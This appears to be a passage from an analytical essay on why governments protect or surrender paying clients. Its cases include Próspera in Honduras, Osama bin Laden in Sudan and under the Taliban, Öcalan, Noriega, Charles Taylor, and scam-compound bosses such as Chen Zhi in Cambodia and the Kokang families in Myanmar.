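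The officials were punished more severely than Suárez, their reputed paymaster. Bolivia sent Arce Gómez to the United States in 1989, and an American court later gave him a long sentence for drug trafficking. Bolivia's Supreme Court sentenced García Meza to 30 years in his absence in 1993. Brazil sent him back in 1995, and he died in 2018 while still serving his term. Suárez remained free until 1988, almost six years after elected government returned, and then received a 15-year sentence. His money, land and following in the remote lowlands of the Beni protected him for far longer than García Meza did, because the state was too weak to reach him easily there.

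### Próspera and the Honduran zones

Próspera, a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, gives some idea of what formal guarantees can add, because its backers are lawful investors with a published bargain. Its promoters offered capital, jobs and a new source of tax revenue instead of bribes. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes the backers as Silicon Valley magnates and links the zone to the investor Peter Thiel.

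Honduras made its promise in a 2013 law on special economic zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The law let a zone write many of its own rules, set its own taxes and use its own courts. It also protected investors against later changes in policy. Próspera maintains that the law and Honduras's treaties together entitle it to 50 years of legal stability.

Investors had reason to doubt the promise. In 2012 the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version of the scheme as unconstitutional. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges, officially over a different ruling, and then passed the new law. If Congress could remove judges who stood in the way of the zones, a later Congress might find judges who opposed them.

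Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones, took office as president in January 2022, and Congress repealed the law in April. Próspera's parent company responded with a claim of about $10.7 billion at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, under the free-trade agreement between the United States and Central America. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, although leaving does not cancel cases already under way. That September, its Supreme Court went further than the repeal by ruling that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start, which meant the original promise had never been valid.

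Próspera nevertheless stayed in Roatán. El Mostrador reported in June 2026 that the company was consolidating its hold on land there and pursuing its claim despite the court's rulings. A smuggler whose protector had fallen could hardly have done the same, but Próspera can operate openly, hire lawyers and threaten the state with a very large debt. Any government that evicted it by force would risk strengthening its case.

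Another election brought President Nasry Asfura to office in January 2026, and it has helped investors in general more than it has helped the zones. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) announced the country's return to ICSID after almost two years outside, and quoted the head of the central bank on the value of clear rules. *Honduras ICSID Return* (Gómez, 2026) reports that the return had taken effect by 17 August. But the special zones were still legally void in late September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). A president who wants foreign capital can rejoin a treaty fairly easily, but it is much harder to revive a status that the Supreme Court has declared unconstitutional, and Asfura may not want to risk political support by trying.

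The claim is also worth less than its headline figure, because the company has demanded that sum but no tribunal has awarded it. *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim against Honduras by JLL Capital, a Mexican company. That separate dispute does not predict Próspera's result, but it shows that an investor can lose before anyone considers whether the host broke its promises. Even so, a 5% chance of winning in full (an invented figure) would make Próspera's claim worth more than $500 million before legal costs. That is reason enough to keep going, and it gives the company something to trade in a settlement.

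Vesco and Próspera were both protected by statutes that later legislatures replaced or repealed. Vesco's lasted about two years and seven months, and Próspera's about nine years. Vesco had nothing to sue for after the change, but Próspera has based its claim on the repeal. Próspera's guarantees did not stop a new government from withdrawing what an earlier one had granted, but they mean the state may have to pay for doing so. Every later government faces that possible cost until the case ends.

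## Case histories of clients given up, or kept, by the ruler they had paid

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, paid two governments for shelter within ten years. Sudan made him leave in 1996, largely without his investments. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, refused to hand him over and lost power in 2001. Neither host changed leaders while sheltering him, so a change of ruler explains neither outcome. The client and most of his enemies were also the same, which makes the two cases useful for studying why one host gives up a client and another keeps him.

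### Bin Laden in Sudan, 1991 to 1996

Bin Laden's bargain with Sudan was fairly explicit. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, Hassan al-Turabi invited him in 1989. Turabi was an Islamist politician whose party belonged to the coalition that had just seized power. Bin Laden agreed to help in the war against separatists in southern Sudan and to build some roads. In return, Turabi would let him use the country as a base for his businesses and for preparing jihad. Bin Laden arrived in 1991, and his construction company built a highway from the capital, Khartoum, to Port Sudan on the Red Sea.

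Popular accounts greatly overstated how much bin Laden had to spend. Kranish (2001), in *Bin Laden Delivered Weapons, Profits*, reported that he had put $50 million into a Sudanese bank, and American officials believed for years that he had inherited about $300 million. The 9/11 Commission staff study *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* found that his family had given him about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994, or perhaps $24 million in all, about half of what he had reportedly put into the bank. The Saudi government then made his family sell his share of the family company and froze the proceeds.

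He was also reputed to own 35 companies in Sudan, though some may never have been his and others were small or barely viable. The staff study suggests that he bought them more to gain influence with the government than to make money. If so, they were closer to protection payments than to ordinary investments, and their poor profits are little evidence that they failed.

By 1995 bin Laden's presence was becoming a liability for Sudan. The United States had listed the country as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, and Egypt, Libya and other governments in the region wanted it to stop sheltering their opponents. In June 1995 members of an Egyptian group tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. Sudan had sheltered the attackers, and bin Laden had helped them. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, so the UN Security Council passed a resolution criticizing it and, in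 April 1996, imposed sanctions. Meanwhile, Turabi's faction, which had promised him protection, was losing power to supporters of the president, General Omar al-Bashir.

Bin Laden was also running short of money. The Sudanese currency had weakened, some of his companies lacked funds, and officials had become less obliging, which raised the cost of doing business. One of his agents, who had skimmed about $110,000, defected to the United States after bin Laden asked for the money back. Then the Sudanese government told bin Laden that it would give in to Libya and stop sheltering Libyan militants. He had to tell his Libyan followers that he could no longer protect them, and several broke with him.

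Sudan tried to get something in return for giving up bin Laden. It offered to send him to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him, but they had already revoked his citizenship and did not want him back. In February 1996 Sudanese officials began asking the United States and other governments what might ease the pressure on Sudan. A Sudanese minister later claimed that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden to the Americans. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* reports no credible evidence of such an offer. The American ambassador had instructions only to push for expulsion, because no American court had yet indicted bin Laden.

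Bin Laden left for Afghanistan on 19 May 1996. According to an EBSCO reference article, he had threatened earlier that year to leave and take his money with him. The threat can't have given him much leverage, because he had little money left and couldn't take the highway with him. The government cancelled the registration of his main companies and put some of them up for sale. An al-Qaeda detainee said the government took everything bin Laden owned in Sudan. Detainees are not always reliable, but the 9/11 Commission's staff also concluded that he left with practically nothing.

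Outside pressure and expropriation therefore came at the same time. The expulsion made the seizure safer because a stateless exile had no government to complain on his behalf, so C, in Shotts's terms, was close to zero.

Sudan gained little from expelling bin Laden. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that Washington linked to him on disputed evidence. Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, notes that the American government was by then calling Sudan a "strong partner" against terrorism while keeping it on the list of sponsors. Sudan stayed on the list until December 2020, more than 24 years after bin Laden left. In the meantime it had given Washington other reasons for hostility, above all the killing in Darfur, so the delay was not simply a broken promise.

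### Bin Laden and the Taliban, 1996 to 2001

Bin Laden landed in Jalalabad without an invitation from the Taliban, who did not yet control the city, and stayed with the head of another faction. The Taliban inherited him when they captured the city in September 1996. He was nearly broke, so they cannot have kept him at first for money he was already paying, but they may have believed, as the Americans did, that he had a $300 million fortune.

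Bin Laden soon rebuilt his income from donors, mostly in the Gulf. The staff study estimates that he paid the Taliban between $10 million and $20 million a year for safe haven. The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year, so protection took up between a third and two-thirds of its budget. The 9/11 Commission's *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks* describes the money as going to the Taliban and its officials, which suggests that individuals received some of it. The Taliban apparently came to rely on al-Qaeda for more of their arms, vehicles and other goods, and even for social projects.

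In exchange, al-Qaeda's members entered and left the country without visas, drove with Defence Ministry number plates and carried cash on the state airline. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that bin Laden supported, though only a few hundred joined al-Qaeda.

The Taliban wanted some restraint from Bin Laden. He had promised their leader, Mullah Omar, to be discreet, but in March 1997 he gave CNN an inflammatory interview. Omar responded by moving him to Kandahar, probably to watch him more closely. TRANSCEND's *Taliban Regime Pressed Bin Laden on Anti-U.S. Terror* draws on a memoir by Abu'l Walid al-Masri, an Egyptian who worked with both sides and describes friction between them. He had come to sympathise with the Afghans, so he may have exaggerated their objections.

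In the summer of 1998 the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, used incentives and threats to get Omar to promise to expel bin Laden. On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, and the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. Two days after the strikes, Omar told an American official that he was open to talks. But when Turki returned in September, Omar refused to keep his promise and the two men shouted at each other. Turki told the Americans that the Taliban were "idiots and liars", according to testimony reported by UPI (2004). Saudi Arabia, one of only three governments that recognised the Taliban, suspended relations.

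Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, think the missile strikes backfired by rallying support for bin Laden and adding to his mystique. That is plausible, but Omar may never have meant to keep his promise, in which case the strikes only gave him an excuse to break it.

Economic pressure did no better. The United States imposed sanctions in July 1999, the UN added economic and travel sanctions that autumn, and an arms embargo followed in December 2000. Omar cared little about foreign trade, and Pakistan, his main backer, kept sending military help. At the end of 1999 the Taliban's ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. The vote is weak evidence of what they thought, because Omar had executed at least one subordinate who opposed the policy. American officials had tried inducements, warnings and sanctions since 1997. The Independent's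 *September 11* quotes the Commission staff's conclusion that all of them failed.

The largest inducement would have been a Saudi payment of $250 million to the Taliban in exchange for bin Laden, an idea that the 9/11 Commission traces to two senior officials at the State Department. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, objected to giving so much to such a regime, and the proposal was dropped. The sum was worth between 12 and 25 years of al-Qaeda's payments. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a ruler certain of keeping power for ever would value $20 million a year at only $200 million. The loyalty formula therefore predicts that Omar would have given up bin Laden for the money, but nobody tested this. His conduct is good evidence that he could withstand sanctions, but weaker evidence that he would have refused such a large sum.

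A client can face threats from local people even when the ruler stays loyal. The CIA tried to bypass bin Laden's host by recruiting Afghan tribesmen to seize him from his compound near Kandahar, and it rehearsed the raid several times. Its officers put the chance of success at 30% to 40%, and its leaders called the plan off in May 1998.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded bin Laden and threatened war. The Taliban asked for evidence of his guilt, and a council of clerics suggested that he leave voluntarily. Once the bombing began in October, the Taliban offered to discuss sending him to a third country if it stopped, but the United States refused to negotiate. The Taliban lost Kabul in November and Kandahar in December. Bin Laden escaped and lived for almost another ten years, and Bashir, who had given him up, ruled Sudan until 2019.

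### Carlos, Öcalan, a cocaine laboratory and Charles Taylor

Sudan had already surrendered another foreign militant while bin Laden was living in Khartoum. Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, the Venezuelan known as Carlos the Jackal, had led an attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna in 1975, and France wanted him for murder. Syria had made him leave in 1991. In August 1994 Sudan handed him to French agents, who flew him to Paris. According to EBSCO's article, Turabi helped France capture him. Press reports claimed that France gave Sudan satellite photographs of rebel positions in the south, but French officials denied this.

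There is no good evidence that Carlos paid for his shelter. He had few followers left, and Sudan had little use for him. His case is still a clear example of betrayal, because Sudan kept him there until his enemies came to take him. Two years later, Sudan gave bin Laden a chance to leave. One reason for the difference is that France had a strong case against Carlos and wanted him, whereas no government both had a charge ready against bin Laden and wanted to take him.

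Abdullah Öcalan led the PKK, a Kurdish movement that had been fighting Turkey since 1984. He lived in Syria for almost 20 years. Syria sheltered him for political reasons, mainly to gain leverage over Turkey in disputes about the waters of the Euphrates and a border province. Nothing suggests that Syria kept him for money, though the PKK could have paid. An estimate that Byman and colleagues cite puts its income in the mid-1990s at between $200 million and $500 million a year.

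In the autumn of 1998 Turkey moved troops to the Syrian border and threatened war. Öcalan left Syria on 9 October, and within two weeks Syria had agreed to treat the PKK as a terrorist organisation and close its camps. Syria did not hand him over to Turkey, but he failed to find a lasting refuge in Russia, Italy or Greece, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999. Byman and colleagues think losing Syria's support played a major part in the PKK's collapse, which fits Carter's finding about groups that lose a sponsor. The collapse was temporary, and the PKK resumed fighting in 2004.

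Syria could give up Öcalan, the PKK's leader, relatively easily when Turkey threatened it. Fraiman's *Not in your backyard* argues that a host under threat considers both the armed group's value to its foreign policy and how much acting against the group would hurt it at home. The paper tests this on the PKK in Syria, Palestinian fighters in Jordan and the PKK in Iraqi Kurdistan. Öcalan was valuable to Syria abroad, but the PKK had not challenged the Syrian government, which could remove him without fighting a war of its own. Turkey's demands also covered only one man and a few camps, so Syria could comply within days and everyone could see that it had.

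In Panama, by contrast, money was central, if the American charges were true. General Manuel Noriega controlled the country's armed forces and, from 1983, the country itself. According to the court's summary of the charges in *US v. Noriega*, Colombia's Medellín cartel paid him to protect its cocaine shipments, supply it with chemicals, and shelter its members when Colombia cracked down on them after the murder of its justice minister in April 1984. He allegedly also agreed to protect a cocaine laboratory in Darién, the jungle province next to Colombia, but Panamanian troops raided it within weeks of the murder.

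The Los Angeles Times' *Panama's Leader Noriega Indicted in 2 Drug Cases* reported that, according to the indictment, the cartel's leaders were furious and Noriega went to Havana so that Fidel Castro could mediate. Prosecutors said that Castro negotiated a settlement. A CIA officer testified that Noriega had told him before the trip that the talks would be about the wars in El Salvador and Nicaragua. Noriega could have lied to him, or discussed both subjects.

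Nobody has established why the troops went in. Noriega was also cooperating with American drug agents and may have wanted to give them a success. He may have wanted to frighten the cartel into paying more. Or the cartel may have paid the wrong man. *Witness Says Noriega Aide Received $4-Million Payoff* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports a go-between's testimony that he gave the cartel's $4 million to Lieutenant Colonel Julián Melo, an aide to Noriega. But a chronology in *General Coke?* lists a different courier, who delivered $4 million to Noriega himself during the spring and summer of 1984 so that the cartel could move much of its business to Panama. Noriega dismissed Melo after the raid, either because Melo had sold protection on his own account or perhaps because Noriega needed someone to blame.

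The evidence of payment has a further weakness. *Cartel Drug Bosses Helped U.S Convict Noriega* recounts that a star witness, Ricardo Bilonick, came forward only after the rival Cali cartel had promised him $1.25 million. Bilonick's airline had flown cocaine through Panama, so he was in a position to know about the bribes, and he may have told the truth despite the promised money. American courts refused to grant Noriega a new trial over the payment. The Medellín cartel probably did buy protection in Panama, but it is probably not safe to rely on any particular account of who received what.

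Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, received asylum in Nigeria in August 2003 under a deal to end his country's civil war. Rebels were besieging his capital, and an international court in Sierra Leone had indicted him for war crimes. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, took him in with the support of other governments that wanted him out of Liberia. There is no good evidence that Taylor paid for this shelter, although he had plenty of money. Nigeria wanted peace in the region and had soldiers in the peacekeeping force.

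Obasanjo resisted demands to send Taylor to the court. In late 2003 the United States Congress approved a $2 million reward for Taylor's capture, with no visible effect. Obasanjo said he would give Taylor up only if an elected Liberian government asked for him. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf became president of Liberia in January 2006 and asked for him in March. Obasanjo announced that Liberia was free to collect Taylor, who disappeared from his villa two days later. Nigerian police caught him near the border with Cameroon on 29 March, just before Obasanjo was due to meet President George W. Bush at the White House. The court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

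Taylor lost his shelter because the leadership changed in Liberia, which had a claim on him, while his protector, Obasanjo, stayed in office. Obasanjo could say that he had kept to his stated condition. He had good reason to say so, since other rulers would be less willing to step down in exchange for asylum if they expected the host to give them up a few years later. Reputation probably restrained him more than it would a ruler who takes secret bribes, because the whole region was watching.

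### Hosts that will not act and hosts that cannot

Arsenault and Bacon classify safe havens by whether the host government wants the group there and whether it could remove the group if it tried. They call a haven government-sponsored if the host supports the group and could remove it, and government-enabled if the host supports the group but could not. In a contested haven, the host opposes the group but is too weak to drive it out. There is no fourth type, because a government that opposes the group and can remove it will do so.

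Arsenault and Bacon measure a government's capacity to act against a particular group in a particular place, not the general strength of the state. A government might easily arrest a foreigner in its capital but be helpless against a militia in its mountains. They also distinguish the capacity to create a haven from the capacity to end one, because a government can create a haven just by looking away but may need an army or a working court system to end it. Because weak states are seldom united, they look at whoever controls the policy. In Sudan, control shifted from Turabi's faction towards Bashir's, while in Afghanistan Omar always held it.

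All six shelters described so far were probably government-sponsored when they began, or became so soon after.

| Client and host | Did the client buy protection? | What put pressure on the host | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden, Sudan | Yes, partly with a road and companies | Sanctions and hostile neighbours | Made him leave and seized his assets |
| Bin Laden, the Taliban | Yes, after an unpaid start | Sanctions, missiles, then invasion | Kept him |
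| Carlos, Sudan | No good evidence | A French request | Handed him to France |
| Öcalan, Syria | No, Syria wanted leverage | A threat of war | Made him leave |
| Medellín cartel, Panama | Yes, if the charges were true | Unclear | Raided the laboratory, then allegedly made peace |
| Taylor, Nigeria | No good evidence | A Liberian request and American pressure | Let Liberia have him |

The Taliban belong in the same category as the hosts that gave way, so the category cannot explain why the Taliban held out. It is more useful for showing which clients a host is able to betray. The Taliban's place in it is slightly uncertain, because al-Qaeda had armed men around bin Laden and the Taliban might have had to fight them. Arsenault and Bacon still count Afghanistan among the hosts with some capacity to end the havens they sponsored.

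Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, who studied 70 years of Israeli attempts to make Arab governments act against armed groups on their soil, also find that capacity matters. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape*, they conclude that such pressure succeeds only against strong regimes, because a host needs unity and working institutions to move against a group. Syria was strong in this sense. Threatening a host that cannot control its client adds to the host's troubles without making it more able to act.

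The typology classes hosts as supportive whether they protect a guest for money or because they share its beliefs, although a bounty is more likely to tempt those that do it for money. Bought protection therefore requires a third question, about what the host receives and how easily it could get the same thing from someone else.

### Shelters that lasted for decades

Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the Pakistani group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks, has outlasted almost every client described here. Pakistan's army has supported it since the 1990s as a cheap weapon against India, a stronger neighbour. When Arsenault and Bacon wrote in 2014, the group had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore and ran schools, ambulances and blood banks across the country. Money flowed mainly from the army to the group, especially in its early years, so the army was sponsoring the group rather than selling it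 protection.

The Pakistani army could once have closed Lashkar-e-Tayyiba down fairly easily, but the task grew the longer it waited. Arsenault and Bacon judge that the army had lost the ability to do so easily by 2014, which changed the haven from government-sponsored to government-enabled. The group had found its own donors in the Gulf and Europe. It recruited in the same parts of Punjab as the army, and former officers had joined it. It also refused to fight inside Pakistan while other militants were attacking the state, so turning on it risked making a loyal ally into another enemy.

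Later pressure has changed the terms of Pakistan's protection but not ended it. In 2018 an international body that polices money laundering put Pakistan on its watch list, and in 2020 a Pakistani court jailed the group's founder, Hafiz Saeed, for financing terrorism. Pakistan came off the list in 2022. India still considered the group's headquarters near Lahore a target, and bombed it in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan seems to have conceded only what it needed to get off the list, and kept most of its arrangement with the group.

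Greece tolerated a domestic group for almost as long. 17 November, a small Marxist organisation, began by killing the CIA's station chief in Athens in 1975 and went on to murder more than 20 people. Greek police caught no members until 2002, when a bomb exploded in the hands of one of them. Byman counts Greece among the passive sponsors. 17 November paid nobody for its shelter, which lasted because many Greeks sympathised with its hostility to the United States and it did not seriously threaten the government. The approaching 2004 Olympics made the security problem much more embarrassing.

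These two long periods of shelter partly offset the bias towards famous collapses. They show that a host can resist pressure for decades when it wants what the group does or barely notices the burden of sheltering it. But neither group was a paying client, so the cases do not show that payment alone could make a host resist for as long.

### Who gets kept

Shared beliefs are the most common explanation for the Taliban's loyalty, and some evidence supports it. Taliban delegates told an American ambassador that expelling a guest was against their culture, and the 9/11 Commission describes the tie between bin Laden and the leadership as deep and personal. The Taliban's later behaviour is also consistent with it. In July 2022, less than a year after they retook Kabul, an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house there. By then al-Qaeda was much poorer and could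 hardly have been an important source of money.

Ideology did not save bin Laden in Sudan, however. Turabi shared his hope of uniting militant Islamists and held conferences to bring them together. Shared beliefs may protect a client only when the person who makes the decisions holds them. Cuba offers another comparison, between two clients of the same host. It imprisoned Vesco once he had little left to offer, but it sheltered Assata Shakur, a Black revolutionary who had escaped from an American prison, from 1984 until her death in 2025. The FBI and New Jersey had together offered up to $2 million for her since 2013. Shakur brought Cuba almost no business, but she was a political symbol, and her value did not run out as Vesco's did.

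Dependence explains about equally well why bin Laden's two hosts treated him differently. He had paid Sudan largely with a road and companies, which stayed there when he left. He paid the Taliban from donations that arrived every year because foreign supporters trusted him, and that income would have stopped if Omar had handed him over. Thomas and Worrall's model predicts this difference, since only future payments give a host a reason to keep its word. Al-Qaeda also supplied fighters for the Taliban's civil war. Two days before the attacks on the United States, its agents assassinated Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Taliban's most capable opponent.

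Sanctions may have made the Taliban more dependent on al-Qaeda's money, because a government that loses other foreign money needs its remaining funders more. But the Taliban also taxed the opium trade and received help from Pakistan, and nobody knows what share of their income came from al-Qaeda. Dependence also can't explain why they accepted bin Laden in 1996, when he had nothing.

Fear of the client is a better explanation for Pakistan than for the other cases, because Pakistan's army had reason to think that Lashkar-e-Tayyiba could hurt it badly. Carlos and Taylor had no forces that could threaten their hosts, and Öcalan's fighters were busy fighting Turkey. Al-Qaeda had enough men in Afghanistan to make an arrest bloody, but when Omar ordered bin Laden to move to Kandahar in 1997, he went. If fear mattered there, it probably mattered more in 2001 than at the start.

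Sudan expelled bin Laden although nobody would reward it for doing so, so the lack of an attractive offer explains little about its decision. It explains more about why the Taliban kept him before September 2001. Outsiders threatened them and withheld benefits, but never offered a large reward. Sudan's experience also gave other hosts little reason to trust an American promise of better relations, though there is no sign that Omar reasoned this way. Turkey's promise to Syria was easier to make credible, because Syria could watch Turkish troops go home.

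The Taliban's refusal to hand over bin Laden in the autumn of 2001 is hard to explain by interest alone. Al-Qaeda's $20 million a year was worth far less to them than control of Afghanistan. Mullah Omar may have valued his duty to a guest and his standing among Islamists above his government. He may also have misjudged the danger. The Americans had answered the embassy bombings with a single night of missile strikes, and the Soviet Union had failed to subdue the country in nearly ten years of war. If Omar expected to survive an attack, he could have refused out of ordinary self-interest. Only records from inside the Taliban might settle the question.

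## Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, hosts in Cambodia and Myanmar have given up several clients while journalists, prosecutors and human rights groups watched. The clients ran scam compounds, where workers, many of them trafficked, pose online as lovers or investment advisers and cheat strangers out of their savings. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) quotes a UN estimate that people lost between $88 billion and $114 billion to such scams in 2025. There are far more records of these bargains than of bin Laden's, but China holds several of the most important prisoners and decides what the public hears from them.

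A compound is hard to hide. *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of one alleged owner, describes large dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire, and two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. A compound also needs steady electricity, fast internet and police who stay away. Its owner can't move the buildings, which exposes him to hold-up much like a mine owner, but he can easily move the phones, scripts and experienced managers.

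### What Chen Zhi bought in Cambodia

Chen Zhi, who was born in China in 1987, founded the Prince Group, a Cambodian property, banking and hotel conglomerate. Radio Free Asia (2024) traced his rise through royal decrees and company records. He became a Cambodian citizen in 2014 through a route requiring an investment or donation of about $250,000. In 2017 he became an adviser to the Interior Ministry, and weeks later he went into business with Sar Sokha, the interior minister's son, who became interior minister in 2023.

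Chen also became a personal adviser to the prime minister, Hun Sen, and went with him on a diplomatic mission to Cuba. He had donated more than $18 million to the government by then, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026), a research organisation. These payments and posts were public, and they show that Chen was close to the ruling family, but not that anyone promised to protect criminal activity.

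The indictment alleges that Chen kept ledgers of bribes, one of which recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements to associates for bribes and luxury purchases. The purchases included a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of an unnamed foreign government. Another official allegedly helped Chen get a diplomatic passport in 2020 after receiving watches worth millions of dollars. Prosecutors say that Prince executives paid for warnings of police raids, and that some of the officials the executives dealt with worked for China's police and intelligence ministries.

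No court has tested these claims. Prince told Radio Free Asia that criminals had misused its name, and it denied any part in illegal gambling. The indictment quotes an associate's boast that Prince earned over $30 million a day in 2018. That figure looks doubtful because it comes to about $11 billion a year, close to one estimate of what the whole Cambodian industry made in 2023.

Chen seems to have sold protection as well as bought it. When the US Treasury sanctioned a Cambodian compound operator named Zhao Hui in November 2026, it said he had leased a site from the Prince Group and paid Chen protection fees. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026) reports that Zhao also owned a compound. If the Treasury is right, smaller operators depended on Chen's standing with the government and would also have lost their protector when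 he was arrested.

The ruling party had reason to welcome such men. It had long kept its supporters loyal with kickbacks from logging, land and mining concessions, according to an interview in The Diplomat (2024) with the journalist Jack Davies. By 2023 the forests were badly depleted, and Hun Sen had handed out much of what remained, apparently to secure loyalty before his son Hun Manet succeeded him as prime minister that August. Hun Manet soon made Chen one of his 104 advisers. The bargain survived the succession, as one would expect when the ruling group stays in power.

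At first, China posed the greater threat to Chen. Beijing's police set up a task force to investigate the Prince Group in 2020, and Chinese courts convicted low-level employees in at least seven cases, but none of the judgments named Chen. According to the Global Initiative, which relies here on American prosecutors and an informant, he responded by buying more influence in both countries, moving assets abroad and targeting victims outside China. If so, his operations became less of a problem for the Chinese government but a much bigger one for the American government.

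### From royal adviser to prisoner

On 14 October 2025 the United States unsealed the indictment and, together with Britain, imposed sanctions on Chen and his network. The American list had 146 targets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the same day, in *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, a rule cutting off the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, from the American banking system for laundering at least $4 billion. Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep about $15 billion in bitcoin it already held, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*.

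Cambodia at first responded defensively. Then Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea moved against Chen's assets or his associates, and in December a royal decree revoked his Cambodian citizenship. Cambodian police arrested him on 6 January 2026, and Chinese officers flew him out of Phnom Penh the next day. DW reports that the central bank ordered the liquidation of Prince Bank on 8 January.

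Chen's position had probably looked shaky to insiders for some time. According to a machine-written timeline attached to Caixin Global's (2026) investigation, he heard early in the year that a crackdown was coming, while many of his associates fled. He also held citizenship of Vanuatu, St Lucia and Cyprus, according to the indictment, but he was still in Cambodia when the police came.

Two of Chen's alleged lieutenants followed him to China. Li Xiong, a former chairman of Huione, went on 1 April and Liu Ren on 17 June, according to Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026). The Chinese newspaper calls Huione a subsidiary of the Prince Group, whereas the US Treasury had treated them as separate networks that worked together. Chinese police say Liu helped Chen set up Jinbei, a casino group that ran scam compounds from 2020.

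Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. Later that month Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*, cited a Caixin report that prosecutors had added charges of intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty in the worst cases, and copyright infringement. They had dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds.

Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese police ministry, that Cambodia has returned more than 20,000 fraud suspects. Xinhua is a state news agency and the ministry was reporting its own success, but the number is plausible because Cambodia says it deported 58,266 foreigners of all nationalities between July 2025 and August 2026. However, the "suspects" may include many people who were held in the compounds by force.

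### Why Cambodia acted then, and why it chose China

The sanctions hurt the client as much as they threatened the host. Chen could no longer hope to use $15 billion in bitcoin, banks were freezing his other assets, and legitimate businesses were avoiding him. In the loyalty formula, his future payments had shrunk just as keeping him became riskier for the host. Vesco's value to Cuba fell similarly, but over years, while Chen's value to his host must have fallen within weeks.

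Cambodia's border conflict with Thailand, whose air force bombed several compounds in the second half of 2025, gave it another reason to want China's goodwill. Jason Tower of the Global Initiative told AFP that the arrests were almost certainly the result of private Chinese pressure (The Star, *'Sever the chain'*, 2026). Cambodia said that China had asked for Chen after several months of joint investigation.

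Samady Ou, a Cambodian activist opposed to the government, argues in Asia Times that Phnom Penh handed Chen over because it feared a raid like the one in which American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few days before Chen's arrest. That raid may have hastened the handover, but it cannot have started the process, because Cambodia had revoked Chen's citizenship the month before.

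Sending Chen to China was legally easier than sending him to the United States, because Cambodia has an extradition treaty only with China. Once he was no longer a Cambodian citizen, the government could treat him as a Chinese national returning home. The citizenship he had acquired in 2014 was part of what he had bought, and the government could revoke it.

Law probably doesn't fully explain the choice. An American trial would have put the bribe ledgers before a public court and given Chen a reason to name officials in return for a shorter sentence. Ou thinks Cambodia's leaders would not take that risk. Jacob Sims, a researcher at Harvard, told AFP that China also had reasons to keep Chen out of an American court, since he reportedly had ties to Chinese officials. The indictment's claims about bribery in the Chinese ministries support this view. Both governments could therefore gain from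 the transfer, and Cambodia had reason to prefer it even without a bounty.

Hun Manet has said that his government "did not know that [Chen] was the kingpin", DW reports. The government may not have known his exact role, but Chinese courts had been describing the Prince Group as a criminal organisation since 2020, and Radio Free Asia published their findings almost two years before the arrest. Cambodia's leaders had heard the accusations but acted only after other governments had targeted Chen's fortune.

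### The families of Kokang

In Myanmar, war ended the army's bargains with four families in Kokang, a largely Chinese-speaking district on the border with China. In 2009 the army drove out Kokang's ruler, Peng Jiasheng. His deputy, Bai Suocheng, sided with the army and took over the district. The Bai, Wei, Liu and Ming families then grew rich from casinos and later from scam compounds in the main town, Laukkai. Their gunmen served as border guards under the army's command.

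The families gave the army a loyal militia on a difficult frontier and probably money as well, although no reliable account of the payments has appeared. In return, the army let them govern Kokang largely as they liked. The bargain survived the army's seizure of national power in February 2021 because the families' protectors had carried out the coup.

On 27 October 2023 three rebel armies attacked the military across northeastern Myanmar. Peng's son led one of them and wanted Kokang back. The rebels also announced that they would wipe out the scam industry, which China had been pressing the junta to do with little success. China called for a ceasefire but did not arrange one for the area until January 2024, after the rebels had taken Laukkai. Many analysts concluded that Beijing had let the attack go ahead. No public document proves this, and the rebels had their own reasons to fight, but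 China had enough influence over them that its delay is some evidence for the analysts' conclusion.

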